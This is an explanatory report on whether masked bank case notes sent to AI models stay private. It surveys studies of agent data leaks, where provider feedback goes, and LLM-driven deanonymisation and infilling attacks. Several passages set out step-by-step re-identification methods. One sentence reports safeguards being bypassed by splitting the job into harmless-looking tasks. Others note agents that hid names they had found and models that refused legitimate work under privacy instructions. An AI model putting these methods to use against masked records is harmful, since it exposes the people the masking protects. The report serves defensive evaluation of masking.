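Leak rates were no lower for tool calls and logs. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, agents put unneeded details into tool calls in 62 to 86 per cent of tasks, and the rates for logs were generally higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did so in 74 per cent of tasks for tool calls and 85 per cent for logs. The logs recorded the model's reasoning, so they could contain details that the agent had decided not to send anywhere. A bank that stores such logs with an outside monitoring company can therefore expose those details to that company.

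Of the leaks that the researchers sorted by type, 82 per cent were paraphrases, such as "Account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact balance. Looking up text in the mapping table can't catch a paraphrase. It would find "Elena Marsh" in a message but not "the woman who looks after the rowing club's money".

These rates call for some caution because the study counts a leak whenever an agent shared more than the task required, even if no outsider saw it. The models also date from 2024, and the share of their runs with leaky messages ranged from 28.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 per cent for Mistral Large.

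Leak rates also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. In a separate test of four popular software frameworks for building agents, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of runs. In the main test, runs without attacks leaked just as often as runs with them, so the attacks can't explain the gap between the two tests, though El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to them. In another set of tasks, chosen to test defences, final answers leaked more often (48 per cent) than internal channels (31 per cent). The study is good evidence that data can leak internally even when the final answer is clean, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

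Masking should help, because the analysing agents in Co-Investigator AI exchange placeholders, whereas the agents in AgentLeak exchanged real values. But the agents that check the draft and collect feedback work after the unmasking, and "treasurer" and "rowing club" are never masked. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a filter for messages and shared memory. In 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent.

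### Where the feedback goes

Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can send a whole conversation to a large AI company, even though the investigator types nothing. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* contain the terms for business customers. Google has separate terms for its Workspace office software, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers personal accounts, which matter if an investigator uses one for work.

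| Service | What feedback can include | How long the company keeps it | May the company train models on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, business accounts | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| OpenAI's developer platform | The conversation so far, with uploaded files | No period given | Yes |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | The prompt, source documents or emails, and the answer, unless the user unticks the boxes | Up to 18 months | Not the models behind Workspace |
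| Gemini, personal accounts | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads | Up to 3 years | Yes |

None of these companies trains on business customers' conversations by default, but clicking the feedback button can change how the company may use the text. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users with personal accounts who have opted out of training still allow it for any conversation they rate.

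If the bank's own software has masked the conversation, a rating sends only the masked version. A comment such as "Wrong, Marsh did not have the club's permission" is riskier because the investigator types it into the provider's feedback form, so it may never pass through the bank's masking software. Businesses can switch the feedback feature off in Claude, and OpenAI leaves it off unless an account owner turns it on. OpenAI also tells customers not to include sensitive or confidential information in what they share, which would seem to rule out suspicious activity reports.

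Anthropic removes the link between the feedback and the user and customer IDs before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from personal accounts. These steps protect the investigator and the bank but not Elena Marsh, who doesn't use the service and whose name, if it got through the masking, is in the text itself. Deleting a conversation may not help her either, because once human reviewers have read a chat from a personal account, Google keeps it even after the user deletes it.

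Contractors sometimes read what users send. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot and saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two of them also saw selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. The workers said unmasked personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Meta replied that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but allows them access to it for some personalisation projects. Smith also mentions earlier reports of contractors listening to recordings from Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Xbox.

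Those users had entered their own details into consumer products. A 2026 case involving Meta's camera glasses is closer to the bank's situation because Meta relied on automatic masking. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open?* recounts that Meta said it blurred faces before footage reached outside workers who labelled it for AI training. Workers in Kenya reportedly told Swedish journalists that the blurring often failed. The footage showed people undressing and using the toilet, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Meta ended its contract with the workers' employer, Sama, which affected 1,108 people, and regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. Blurring faces in video differs from masking names in text, but in both cases the people who discover a failure are the outsiders who were not supposed to see the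 personal data.

Sometimes the masking is left to individual workers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says that OpenAI asked contractors for real files from past or current jobs and pointed them to a tool for removing private data. The privacy of the people named in those files then depends on how carefully each contractor uses the tool, and the contractor's employer may have no chance to check the result.

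Feedback vendors are also targets for theft. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hackers posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested the hackers might also have obtained datasets belonging to Mercor's customers. Neither this coverage nor the coverage of Meta concerns bank reports.

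Mercor faces at least seven class actions over its data breach, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The exposed data included screenshots of contractors' computers. A feedback vendor that takes screenshots to monitor its staff makes a second copy of whatever they are reading. A bank that arranged for the vendor to delete the bank's drafts might not know the screenshots exist.

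The Mercor breach began with malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects applications to AI services. The code was designed to steal login credentials. If a bank used such a library to send masked notes to a model, and the server running it also held the credentials for the mapping table, a thief could obtain both the notes and the means of unmasking them.

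## Can people be identified from text whose names are masked?

Someone who steals masked notes without the mapping table has to work out the names from the remaining details. That used to take a skilled investigator hours for each person, so it was rarely worth doing. Language models have made it much cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models read real Reddit users' comments and guess traits such as location, income and sex. The models' first guess was correct up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The models guessed traits rather than names, but models can now also use search engines to look for people with those traits.

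### From clues to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the attack into four steps. Applied to the masked note about Elena Marsh, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Extract clues.** A model reads the note and lists what could identify someone: a woman, a club treasurer, the only rowing club in a town of 8,000.
2. **Search for candidates.** It looks for towns of that size with one rowing club, then for the clubs' committee pages.
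3. **Compare.** It checks each treasurer against the full list of clues. If four towns fit but three of the treasurers are men, one candidate remains.
4. **State a confidence.** It reports high confidence if one person fits much better than the rest, and otherwise gives a low rating or no name.

The last step makes the attack practical on a large scale, because someone with thousands of stolen notes can keep the high-confidence answers and ignore the rest.

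Each step of re-identification also looks like ordinary office work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, got past the safeguards of commercial models by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks. For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking such misuse.

### Scientists in a public dataset

Li tried to identify real people in a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists and used a model to pick out the 24 that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for the publication, gave reasons for and against each candidate, and rated its confidence from "very low" to "very high". Seven interviews produced a "very high" match, and Li accepted six after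 checking them by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Six is a quarter of the 24 most exposed interviews, but only about 5 per cent of the scientists. Finding the publication doesn't always identify the speaker, because a paper may have several authors, though some of the six publications were theses, which have only one.

In several cases, the scientists became identifiable gradually, as they gave more details in response to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

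Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that did the whole search itself on the same dataset. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent proposed names for 11. The researchers judged nine of these names right and two wrong. For the other 22 scientists, the agent refused or gave no name.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) later searched for all 1,250 participants and accepted 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They usually required the same person to turn up in at least three of four runs. This precaution was sensible because 60 of the 124 confident answers in the first run pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. None of these researchers had a list of the real names, so all three counts depend on their judgement of what makes a match convincing.

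### How much text, and how many candidates

To measure success rates reliably, Lermen and colleagues used people whose identities they already knew, users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, usernames and web addresses from the forum profiles but kept details such as employers and interests. An agent with web search identified 226 of 338 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars each.

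In another test the attacker had no web search, only a LinkedIn profile and a pool of forum accounts, one of which belonged to the same person. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 90 per cent of the answers given were right, and varied the size of the pool.

| Accounts in the pool | People correctly matched |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% |

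An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as city and employer, matched 0.1 per cent of people in the full pool. The language models' results roughly follow a line, where N is the number of accounts:

share matched (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by only about nine percentage points. Masking a town's name increases the number of candidates a customer could be confused with, but this may protect her less than one would expect.

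The amount of text made a bigger difference. In a third test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 film fans into two sets, one from Reddit's main film forum and the other from specialist film forums. They then tried to match each person's two sets using only the films they discussed. When 90 per cent of the proposed matches were correct, the researchers matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

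A full case file on Elena Marsh is therefore riskier than a one-paragraph note. However, the researchers counted only films that appeared in both datasets. Similarly, a detail in a bank's file helps an attacker only if it also appears somewhere the attacker can look.

All these rates are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. People who link a forum account to a LinkedIn page aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they are likely to be easier to identify than average.

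### Invented interviews about real people

Wen and Li wanted texts that read like the Anthropic interviews but whose subjects they could identify. They began with 822 people who had introduced themselves and invited questions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA. They collected facts from web pages that these people had linked to, and had a language model write an interview with each person about using AI at work. They told the model to hint at identifying names instead of stating them, and reviewers removed any direct identifiers that remained. The interviews included about half of the collected facts. Thirty human judges tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones and did no better than chance.

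The researchers then told nine models, in 15 configurations, to identify the interviewees. Most could make up to ten web searches per interview, with results from r/IAmA filtered out. The best five configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of interviews.

This scoring was generous because an answer could list several candidates and counted as correct if any was right. But the models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were correct. For the six strongest configurations with search, between 18 and 45 per cent of all the names they offered were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the names they rated "high" or "very high".

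Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) identified 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees without any web search, using only what they had learned in training. Anyone can download and run these models, and no company can then monitor their use or cut off a user who is identifying strangers.

The models' main difficulty was finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91 per cent of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53 per cent of interviews. People who appear on few web pages should therefore be safer, but fame is not the only factor. On average, the models named 51 per cent of professors correctly and with high confidence, but only 6 per cent of actors. Wen and Li explain that a professor's university, field and publications are all listed online and together point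 to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. The actors' interviews also contained fewer of the collected facts than most, which may explain some of the gap.

### What further masking achieved

Wen and Li next tested six defences on 143 interviews, using 12 of the configurations. The first row of the table shows how often the models succeeded with no added defence.

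| Added defence | Characters changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrase passages that a trained model marks as risky | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Remove those passages | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace facts with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

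The interviews in the first row contained no personal names, as if a masking program had already removed them all. Presidio could remove little more because few named entities were left. People could still be identified from ordinary wording, such as a job described alongside a project and a period of time. After Presidio had run, at least one configuration still identified the interviewee in 85.3 per cent of cases. Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3 per cent, which would mean that the other 11 configurations identified nobody it had missed.

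These percentages apply only to the 143 interviews that Wen and Li drew from those at least one configuration had already identified, not to all 822 interviewees or to people in general. The sample also seems to lean towards the interviews that were easiest to identify. Kimi K3 identified 97.2 per cent of the sample before any defence was added, but its result on the full set works out at less than 80 per cent of the interviews that any configuration identified. A bank could use the table to compare defences, but not to estimate what share of its customers an attacker could name.

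Substituting false facts lowered the success rate more than any other change to the text, though only slightly more than removing the risky passages. After the substitution, 44 of the 143 people went unidentified in every configuration. Sometimes, though, a model dismissed a false detail as a transcription error because it contradicted the rest of the text, and named the right person anyway. A bank could restore the true facts afterwards from its mapping table, but the outside model would still be drafting a report about events that never happened.

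The privacy instruction had the largest effect, but an attacker would leave it out. It is more relevant to a bank that wants to keep its own agents from identifying people by accident, and even there it mostly affected what the models reported. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already appeared in the model's search results. In 58 per cent, the model described the person in detail without giving the name. Anyone who could read the agent's search log might therefore learn who the person was, even when the agent appeared to have refused to identify them.

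### Identification nobody asked for

In the experiments above, someone had told the model to find a person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether models also identify people in the course of other work. They gave each model two tables of ten people, one with customer IDs and one anonymous. Only one person was in both tables, which shared five kinds of detail, such as how often someone had asked for a refund. The user then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more.

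Claude 4.5 matched the person who appeared in both tables in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. When the user explicitly asked for a match, the averages rose to 92 per cent for Claude 4.5 and 85 per cent for GPT-5. The tables were small and contained no near-duplicates, so matching was easier than it would be with real customer records.

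Instructing Claude not to link records reduced its match rate during ordinary analysis from 77 to 7 per cent, while its task completion score fell only from 97 to 92 per cent. When the user named a person to find, the same instruction prevented nearly all matches, but the task completion score fell from 99 to 45 per cent because Claude also refused legitimate parts of the work.

Something similar could happen at a feedback vendor. Suppose an analyst wants to know why investigators keep correcting the bank's reports about clubs, and gives an agent the masked reports and a public list of club officers. The agent might name Elena Marsh in its answer, although the analyst was not trying to identify her.

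Ko and colleagues also tested a case close to reversible masking. They took 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained private matters, replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified one person, which the researchers could check because the conversations came from at most 12 people. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group. The agent did better with search histories that AOL released in 2006, identifying 10 people from 40 histories, but the researchers had picked those 40 because the searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests.

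### Evidence that masking works

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Text Beside the Image*. They ran 13 detectors over 400 discharge letters from a German cardiology dataset and masked whatever any of the detectors flagged. This hid all but one of 2,800 mentions of people, but also masked 13 per cent of the words that weren't identifiers. In a blog post of the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that with enough detectors, masking clinical text "has become very safe".

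Maier and colleagues tried to link mentions of the same patient across masked letters by comparing the surrounding words. A simple version of the attack linked nobody, and a version trained on labelled examples got about one of 138 attempts right. But even on the original letters, the attack reached only 2.73 per cent, because more than half of the patients appeared in just one letter. They acknowledge that the near-zero results "describe the corpus more than the protection". They had also inserted the names into previously de-identified letters, so the most revealing details may already have been missing.

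Their test on 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron is more informative, because the same people recur in many messages. The simple attack ranked the right person first in 72 per cent of attempts before masking and 0.9 per cent afterwards. The trained version reached 3.9 per cent. This is a large reduction, but the 13 detectors also masked 38 per cent of the ordinary words, which would leave an outside model with little usable text.

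When the researchers masked only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the simple attack's success rate rose to 5.1 per cent. Maier advises spending money on finding more names instead of devising cleverer stand-ins.

In a third attack, a language model was asked which of ten names belonged in a masked passage, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. With court judgments, the model chose correctly 34 per cent of the time when the text contained placeholders and 11 per cent when it contained surrogates. The researchers suspect that the model was trained on the published judgments and that false names interfered with its recall. If so, surrogates give little lasting protection, because anyone who knows the method can turn them back into placeholders. With the German letters, which are not freely available, the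 model did no better than guessing with either placeholders or surrogates.

### Why the results differ

Maier finds that the risk of identification comes from names the software misses, while Wen and Li find that it comes from the ordinary wording left after every name is removed. The tests differed in how much public information was available about the people, what other sources the attacker could use, and what counted as a successful identification.

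| Test | Public information about the people | What the attacker could use | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Li, invented interviews | Extensive, on pages they had linked to themselves | Web search and training data | Naming the person |
| Li, scientists | Their publications | Web search | Finding the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues, account matching | Active accounts on two websites | A pool that contained the right account | Choosing the right account |
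| Ko and colleagues, two tables | None, as the data was synthetic | A second table about one of the same people | Matching the two records |
| Maier and colleagues, German letters | Probably little about their illnesses | Other letters, or a list of ten names | Ranking the right person first |

The attackers in Maier and colleagues' study could not search the web. They could compare a masked letter only with other masked letters or a short list of names, so a name that the masking had missed was by far their best clue. A web search might not have helped much, because discharge letters describe treatments that patients rarely write about publicly. A scientist's account of a research project, however, may closely match an article that anyone can find.

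Clinical text is less safe from someone who holds the hospital's records. *DIRI* (2024) describes a test on real notes from Weill Cornell Medicine. Even after masking software had hidden every identifier it detected, a system based on language models matched 9 per cent of patients to the right entry in a database of several thousand.

### What this means for bank case notes

None of these studies used reports of suspected money laundering. A bank's notes consist largely of payments, which a stranger can't look up. But a bank employee who can search transactions, but is not allowed to open the mapping table, could find the account of someone who moved 48,250 pounds in five transfers in March 2026. If the bank wants to hide identities from its own staff, it has to mask amounts and dates too, even though the model needs them to describe the case.

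The risk from web searches depends on the customer. Elena Marsh is in much the same position as the professors, because clubs often publish their officers' names and a small town has few rowing clubs. A warehouse worker with an unusual pattern of cash deposits is more like the cardiology patients, unless a newspaper has written about the case.

Even people who seem obscure may leave more public traces than they expect. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents compiled dossiers on consenting volunteers from public sources. The agents answered questions about family, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. The agents started with known people, so the results don't show that they can identify someone from masked text. But an attacker who had narrowed the candidates for the Marsh note to four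 treasurers could use the same method to investigate all four.

Masking a customer's name in a note does not hide the investigator who wrote it. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers, from one text each and without web access. Its accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing it had seen in training, so it is less likely to recognise an investigator who has published nothing, and may be less likely to recognise a customer whose emails the investigator quotes. Rewording may not protect people who write a lot of prompts. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that users remained largely identifiable by their prompts even after software had rewritten them.

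An attacker who works through a bank's notes will also name the wrong people, and more often if few customers can be found online. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of an attacker's answers that are right:

share right = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of people the attacker could find. T is the share of those people whom the attacker names correctly, and F is the share whom the attacker names incorrectly. G is the share of everyone else for whom the attacker gives a name, which must be wrong.

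Suppose that T is 60 per cent and that F and G are both 5 per cent. If all the people in 1,000 notes can be found online, the attacker gets 600 names right and 50 wrong, so 92 per cent of the answers are right. If only 100 of them can be found, the attacker gets 60 right and 50 wrong, so 55 per cent are right. The attacker can reduce errors by keeping only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their attack could still identify about 9 per cent of those who did, with 90 per cent of its answers right.

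The errors matter because these notes are about suspected crimes. If the attacker picks the treasurer of a rowing club in the wrong town, someone unconnected to the case could face blackmail or gossip over transfers that Elena Marsh made.

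## Can the masked words be recovered?

Recovering a masked word is different from identifying a person. An attacker might work out that a masked date was March 2026 and still not know who made the transfers. A member of the rowing club could also recognise Elena Marsh without recovering her account number.

Still, one can lead to the other. Suppose the bank masks organisations as well as people in the investigator's rewritten draft:

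> [PERSON_1], treasurer of [ORGANISATION_1], told the branch that the money was for a new boathouse, but the builder, [PERSON_2], has received nothing.

If a local newspaper has reported that Thornmere Rowing Club is raising money for a boathouse, an attacker who finds the article can fill in [ORGANISATION_1]. The club's website names Elena Marsh as its treasurer, so she must be [PERSON_1].

### Filling one gap at a time

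Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, automated this kind of attack. Their program works as follows:

1. It searches a collection of background documents for the 100 that best match the masked text.
2. It cuts these into short passages and ranks them by how likely they are to contain the words missing from one particular gap.
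3. It gives the best passages, and the text around the gap, to a language model, which proposes the missing words.
4. It writes the proposal into the document and moves on to another gap, until none are left.

The second step needs a specially trained search model, because ordinary ones rely heavily on names, which masked text lacks. The researchers trained theirs to connect, for example, a gap after "the German city of" with a passage about Aachen.

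They tested the program on 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and 298 clinical notes about 85 invented patients. People had masked the rulings by hand. In the other two sets, software had masked every name, date and number it detected. The table shows the share of gaps that a small model, trained for the task, filled with the exact original words.

| Background documents | Biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
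|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General documents | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| The same, plus the originals of other masked texts | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| The same, plus the original of this text | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

The figure in Charpentier and Lison's summary, that attackers can recover up to 80 per cent of masked details, comes from the last row, where the attacker already has the unmasked text and only has to find it and copy the words. Someone who had the bank's original report would not need to fill gaps in the masked one. The last row is more realistic for a passage the bank has copied from a public source, such as a newspaper article.

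Even the "general documents" were quite specific. For each court ruling, they included a news article, a blog post and a court report that a language model had written from the unmasked ruling. For the clinical notes, they included the patient records from which software had generated the notes. The program barely used these records, perhaps because they were in a database format. A bank employee with access to customer records would have similar material and could probably do more with it.

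The search step also limited how much the program could recover. With general documents, 53 per cent of the phrases missing from the biographies appeared in the 100 documents it retrieved. But when the retrieved documents contained the missing phrase, the program ranked a passage with that phrase first only 11 per cent of the time. Some of those passages would not have helped, since a word like "four" appears in many unrelated passages, but the program would probably recover more with a better search tool.

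### Which details come back

Recovery also depended on the kind of detail.

| Detail | No background documents | Everything except the original | With the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First", "second" and so on (biographies) | 51.0% | 54.0% | 87.9% |
| Towns, regions and countries (biographies) | 5.2% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| People's names (biographies) | 0.8% | 2.5% | 74.5% |
| Dates and times (court rulings) | 0.3% | 14.5% | 79.3% |
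| People's names (court rulings) | under 0.1% | 10.1% | 40.3% |
| Case numbers and other codes (court rulings) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.1% |
| Towns, regions and countries (clinical notes) | 0.0% | 62.8% | 98.6% |

A model can guess "first" or "second" from the sentence alone about half the time, so recovering these words says little about how well the attack works. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, make a similar correction when they measure how much a text reveals about someone's sex or occupation. They count only the improvement over what the attacker would guess without seeing the text, as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

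leak = (p − π) ÷ (1 − π)

Here π is the probability the attacker assigns to the right answer before seeing the text, and p is the probability afterwards. Suppose an attacker knows nothing about the club's treasurer and assigns a 50 per cent chance to the treasurer being a woman. If a masked note raises this to 60 per cent, the leak is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If the note contains the word "she", the leak is close to 1.

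The 10.1 per cent figure for names in court rulings probably overstates the danger to the people the masking was meant to protect. In one ruling against Poland, the program correctly restored the name of the government's representative, who also appears in other rulings, but gave the wrong name for the person who brought the case. It recovered only 0.8 per cent of the details that annotators had marked as direct identifiers when it worked without the original. In a bank's files, the same method might recover the name of a branch manager who signs many letters before it recovered a customer's.

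### From recovered words to a name

Charpentier and Lison then tested whether filling the gaps helped identify the person. They gave a second model the filled-in text and a list of candidates, 127 for the court rulings and 85 for the clinical notes.

| Text given to the second model | Right person ranked first, court rulings | Right person ranked first, clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps left blank | 5.5% | 46.3% |
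| Gaps filled using general documents | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| Gaps filled using everything except the original | 4.7% | 62.8% |
| Gaps filled using the original as well | 37.0% | 82.9% |

Filling the gaps in the court rulings made almost no difference without the original. In the clinical notes, the model did well even with the gaps left blank. Charpentier and Lison suspect that the software that generated the notes left clues that real notes would not contain.

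These averages may hide cases like Elena Marsh's. An attacker could guess nearly every masked word in her file wrong and still identify her by recovering the name of the club. A bank that tests its masking this way should look at which words an attacker can recover as well as how many.

### Reasoning and voting

The program filled the gaps in random order, although the order can matter. In the boathouse sentence, the club is easier to work out than its treasurer, and once the attacker knows the club, the treasurer is easy to work out. A wrong guess at the club would lead the attacker to the wrong treasurer.

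In a follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), Charpentier and Lison compared four orders for filling the gaps in the court rulings: top to bottom, bottom to top, random, and most certain first. For the last, the program measures the model's uncertainty about each gap and starts with the least uncertain one.

They also combined the results of several orders by voting. Each run's answer counts in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If two runs produce "Thornmere Rowing Club", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third produces "Thornmere Sailing Club" with 0.6, the rowing club wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

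Finally, they compared two versions of a small model, Qwen3 4B. One answers directly, and the other reasons at length before answering. The table shows the share of gaps each version filled exactly.

| Order | General documents, direct | General documents, reasoning | With originals, direct | With originals, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top to bottom | 10.5% | 12.9% | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| Bottom to top | 11.4% | 13.2% | 36.8% | 53.9% |
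| Random | 11.5% | 14.1% | 37.1% | 53.7% |
| Most certain first | 12.1% | 14.5% | 42.8% | 55.0% |
| Vote across all orders | 14.5% | 15.3% | 48.7% | 57.2% |

Filling the most certain gap first was the best single order in three of the four columns, and voting beat each of the single orders. Reasoning helped most when the attacker had the originals. Without them, it raised the best result by less than one percentage point, took about 25 times as long, and did not recover more direct identifiers (6.6 per cent, against 6.9 per cent without reasoning). The researchers ran each test only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

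The size of the gains also depends on what they are compared with. The small trained model in the first study filled 66.0 per cent of the gaps when it had the original rulings, more than any method in the second study. Neither study used a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so a large current model might recover much more, especially if it could search the web, as the agents that identified people did.

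A model may also have memorized the missing words. Wikipedia and the court's rulings are public, so the models may have been trained on the unmasked versions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines this risk in models that write by filling gaps instead of adding one word after another. The attacker has a redacted copy of the training data and asks the model to fill it in. On emails from Enron, these models revealed more email addresses and phone numbers when they were given the text on both sides of a gap. A bank's reports should not be in any model's training data, but they could end up there if a provider trains on feedback in which the masking missed a name.

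### Undoing random word replacement

Some software replaces words at random throughout the text instead of looking for personal details. It usually favours words with similar meanings, so "treasurer" might become "secretary" or, with more noise, "harbour". Lower values of a setting called epsilon add more noise. Because the software treats each word separately, the words left unchanged can reveal the original words near them. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) describes an early attack that blanks out each word and predicts the original from the words around it.

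In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler method. Their attacker knows which software and setting the victim used, and runs the software the same way on three similar texts. The attacker then shows a language model both versions of each text and asks it to use these examples to restore the victim's text.

One example is an Enron email about a weekend in Bolinas with Karen, David and Nina. With light noise, the software happened to leave all four names unchanged. GPT-4o mini turned the rest into fluent sentences, but several were wrong. With heavy noise, only Bolinas remained of the names, and the model wrote about Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party.

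Meisenbacher and colleagues measured how close the restored text was in meaning to the original, and whether a classifier could identify who had written it. They did not count how many words the models recovered. In one test on restaurant and shop reviews, restoration raised the similarity score from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 means the same meaning. In another, a classifier trained on ordinary emails identified the right sender for 14 per cent of lightly altered Enron emails, 33 per cent once GPT-4o mini had restored them, and 38 per cent of the originals.

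But restoration sometimes made the author harder to recognise. A classifier trained on heavily altered reviews identified the right author for 74 per cent of them, but for only 26 per cent after GPT-4o mini had rewritten them. The researchers therefore suggest that organisations could restore a text themselves before releasing it. This might suit a collection of reviews, but a bank can't use a report that reads fluently but contains invented facts.

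### Undoing scrambled characters

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, scramble individual characters instead of words. They expect the outside model to repair the text before doing its task. A model can easily recover "doctor" from "d&ctBr", but "M%rqh" could be Marsh or March. Ideally, the model repairs the ordinary words but can't recover the names.

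The software decides separately for each character whether to keep it or replace it with one of the 93 other printable characters. The chance of keeping a character is:

e^ε ÷ (93 + e^ε)

At an epsilon of 5.5, each letter has about a 72.5 per cent chance of staying unchanged, so a six-letter word has about a 14.5 per cent chance (0.725^6) of staying intact. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to repair scrambled medical records and counted the words it restored exactly.

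| Epsilon | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.7% | under 0.1% |
| 5.0 | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6.0 | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7.0 | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| 10.0 | 96.9% | 91.1% |

The model recovered sensitive words at about the rate expected if it recovered only those the software had left intact. A second attempt at repair raised the figure at 5.5 only slightly, from 17.9 to 19.3 per cent. The model restored full names less often than single names, and streets less often than cities and states, which come from a shorter list of possibilities. Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend a setting of 5.5 for this model and 6.0 for a small Llama model, which was worse at repairing text. A stronger model than either might need more noise.

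The method depends on the model restoring ordinary words such as "treasurer", "rowing" and "club". This is a weakness in Elena Marsh's case because those words single her out.

An attacker with a list of possible names also has a much easier task, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge. If the club's website names four officers, "M%rqh" is enough to pick out Marsh. The researchers count near misses as failures, but an attacker who gets "Stephenson" and has "Stevenson" on the list has effectively succeeded.

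The account number is also less safe than it looks. At a setting of 5.5, the software changes about two of its eight digits on average, and nine times out of ten a changed digit becomes a letter or symbol. The attacker can then see which digits are missing and may have only about a hundred numbers to try. The software also damages digits in "48,250", so the model that drafts the report has to guess them, and the investigator would have to check every figure.

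### Placeholder, blank or surrogate

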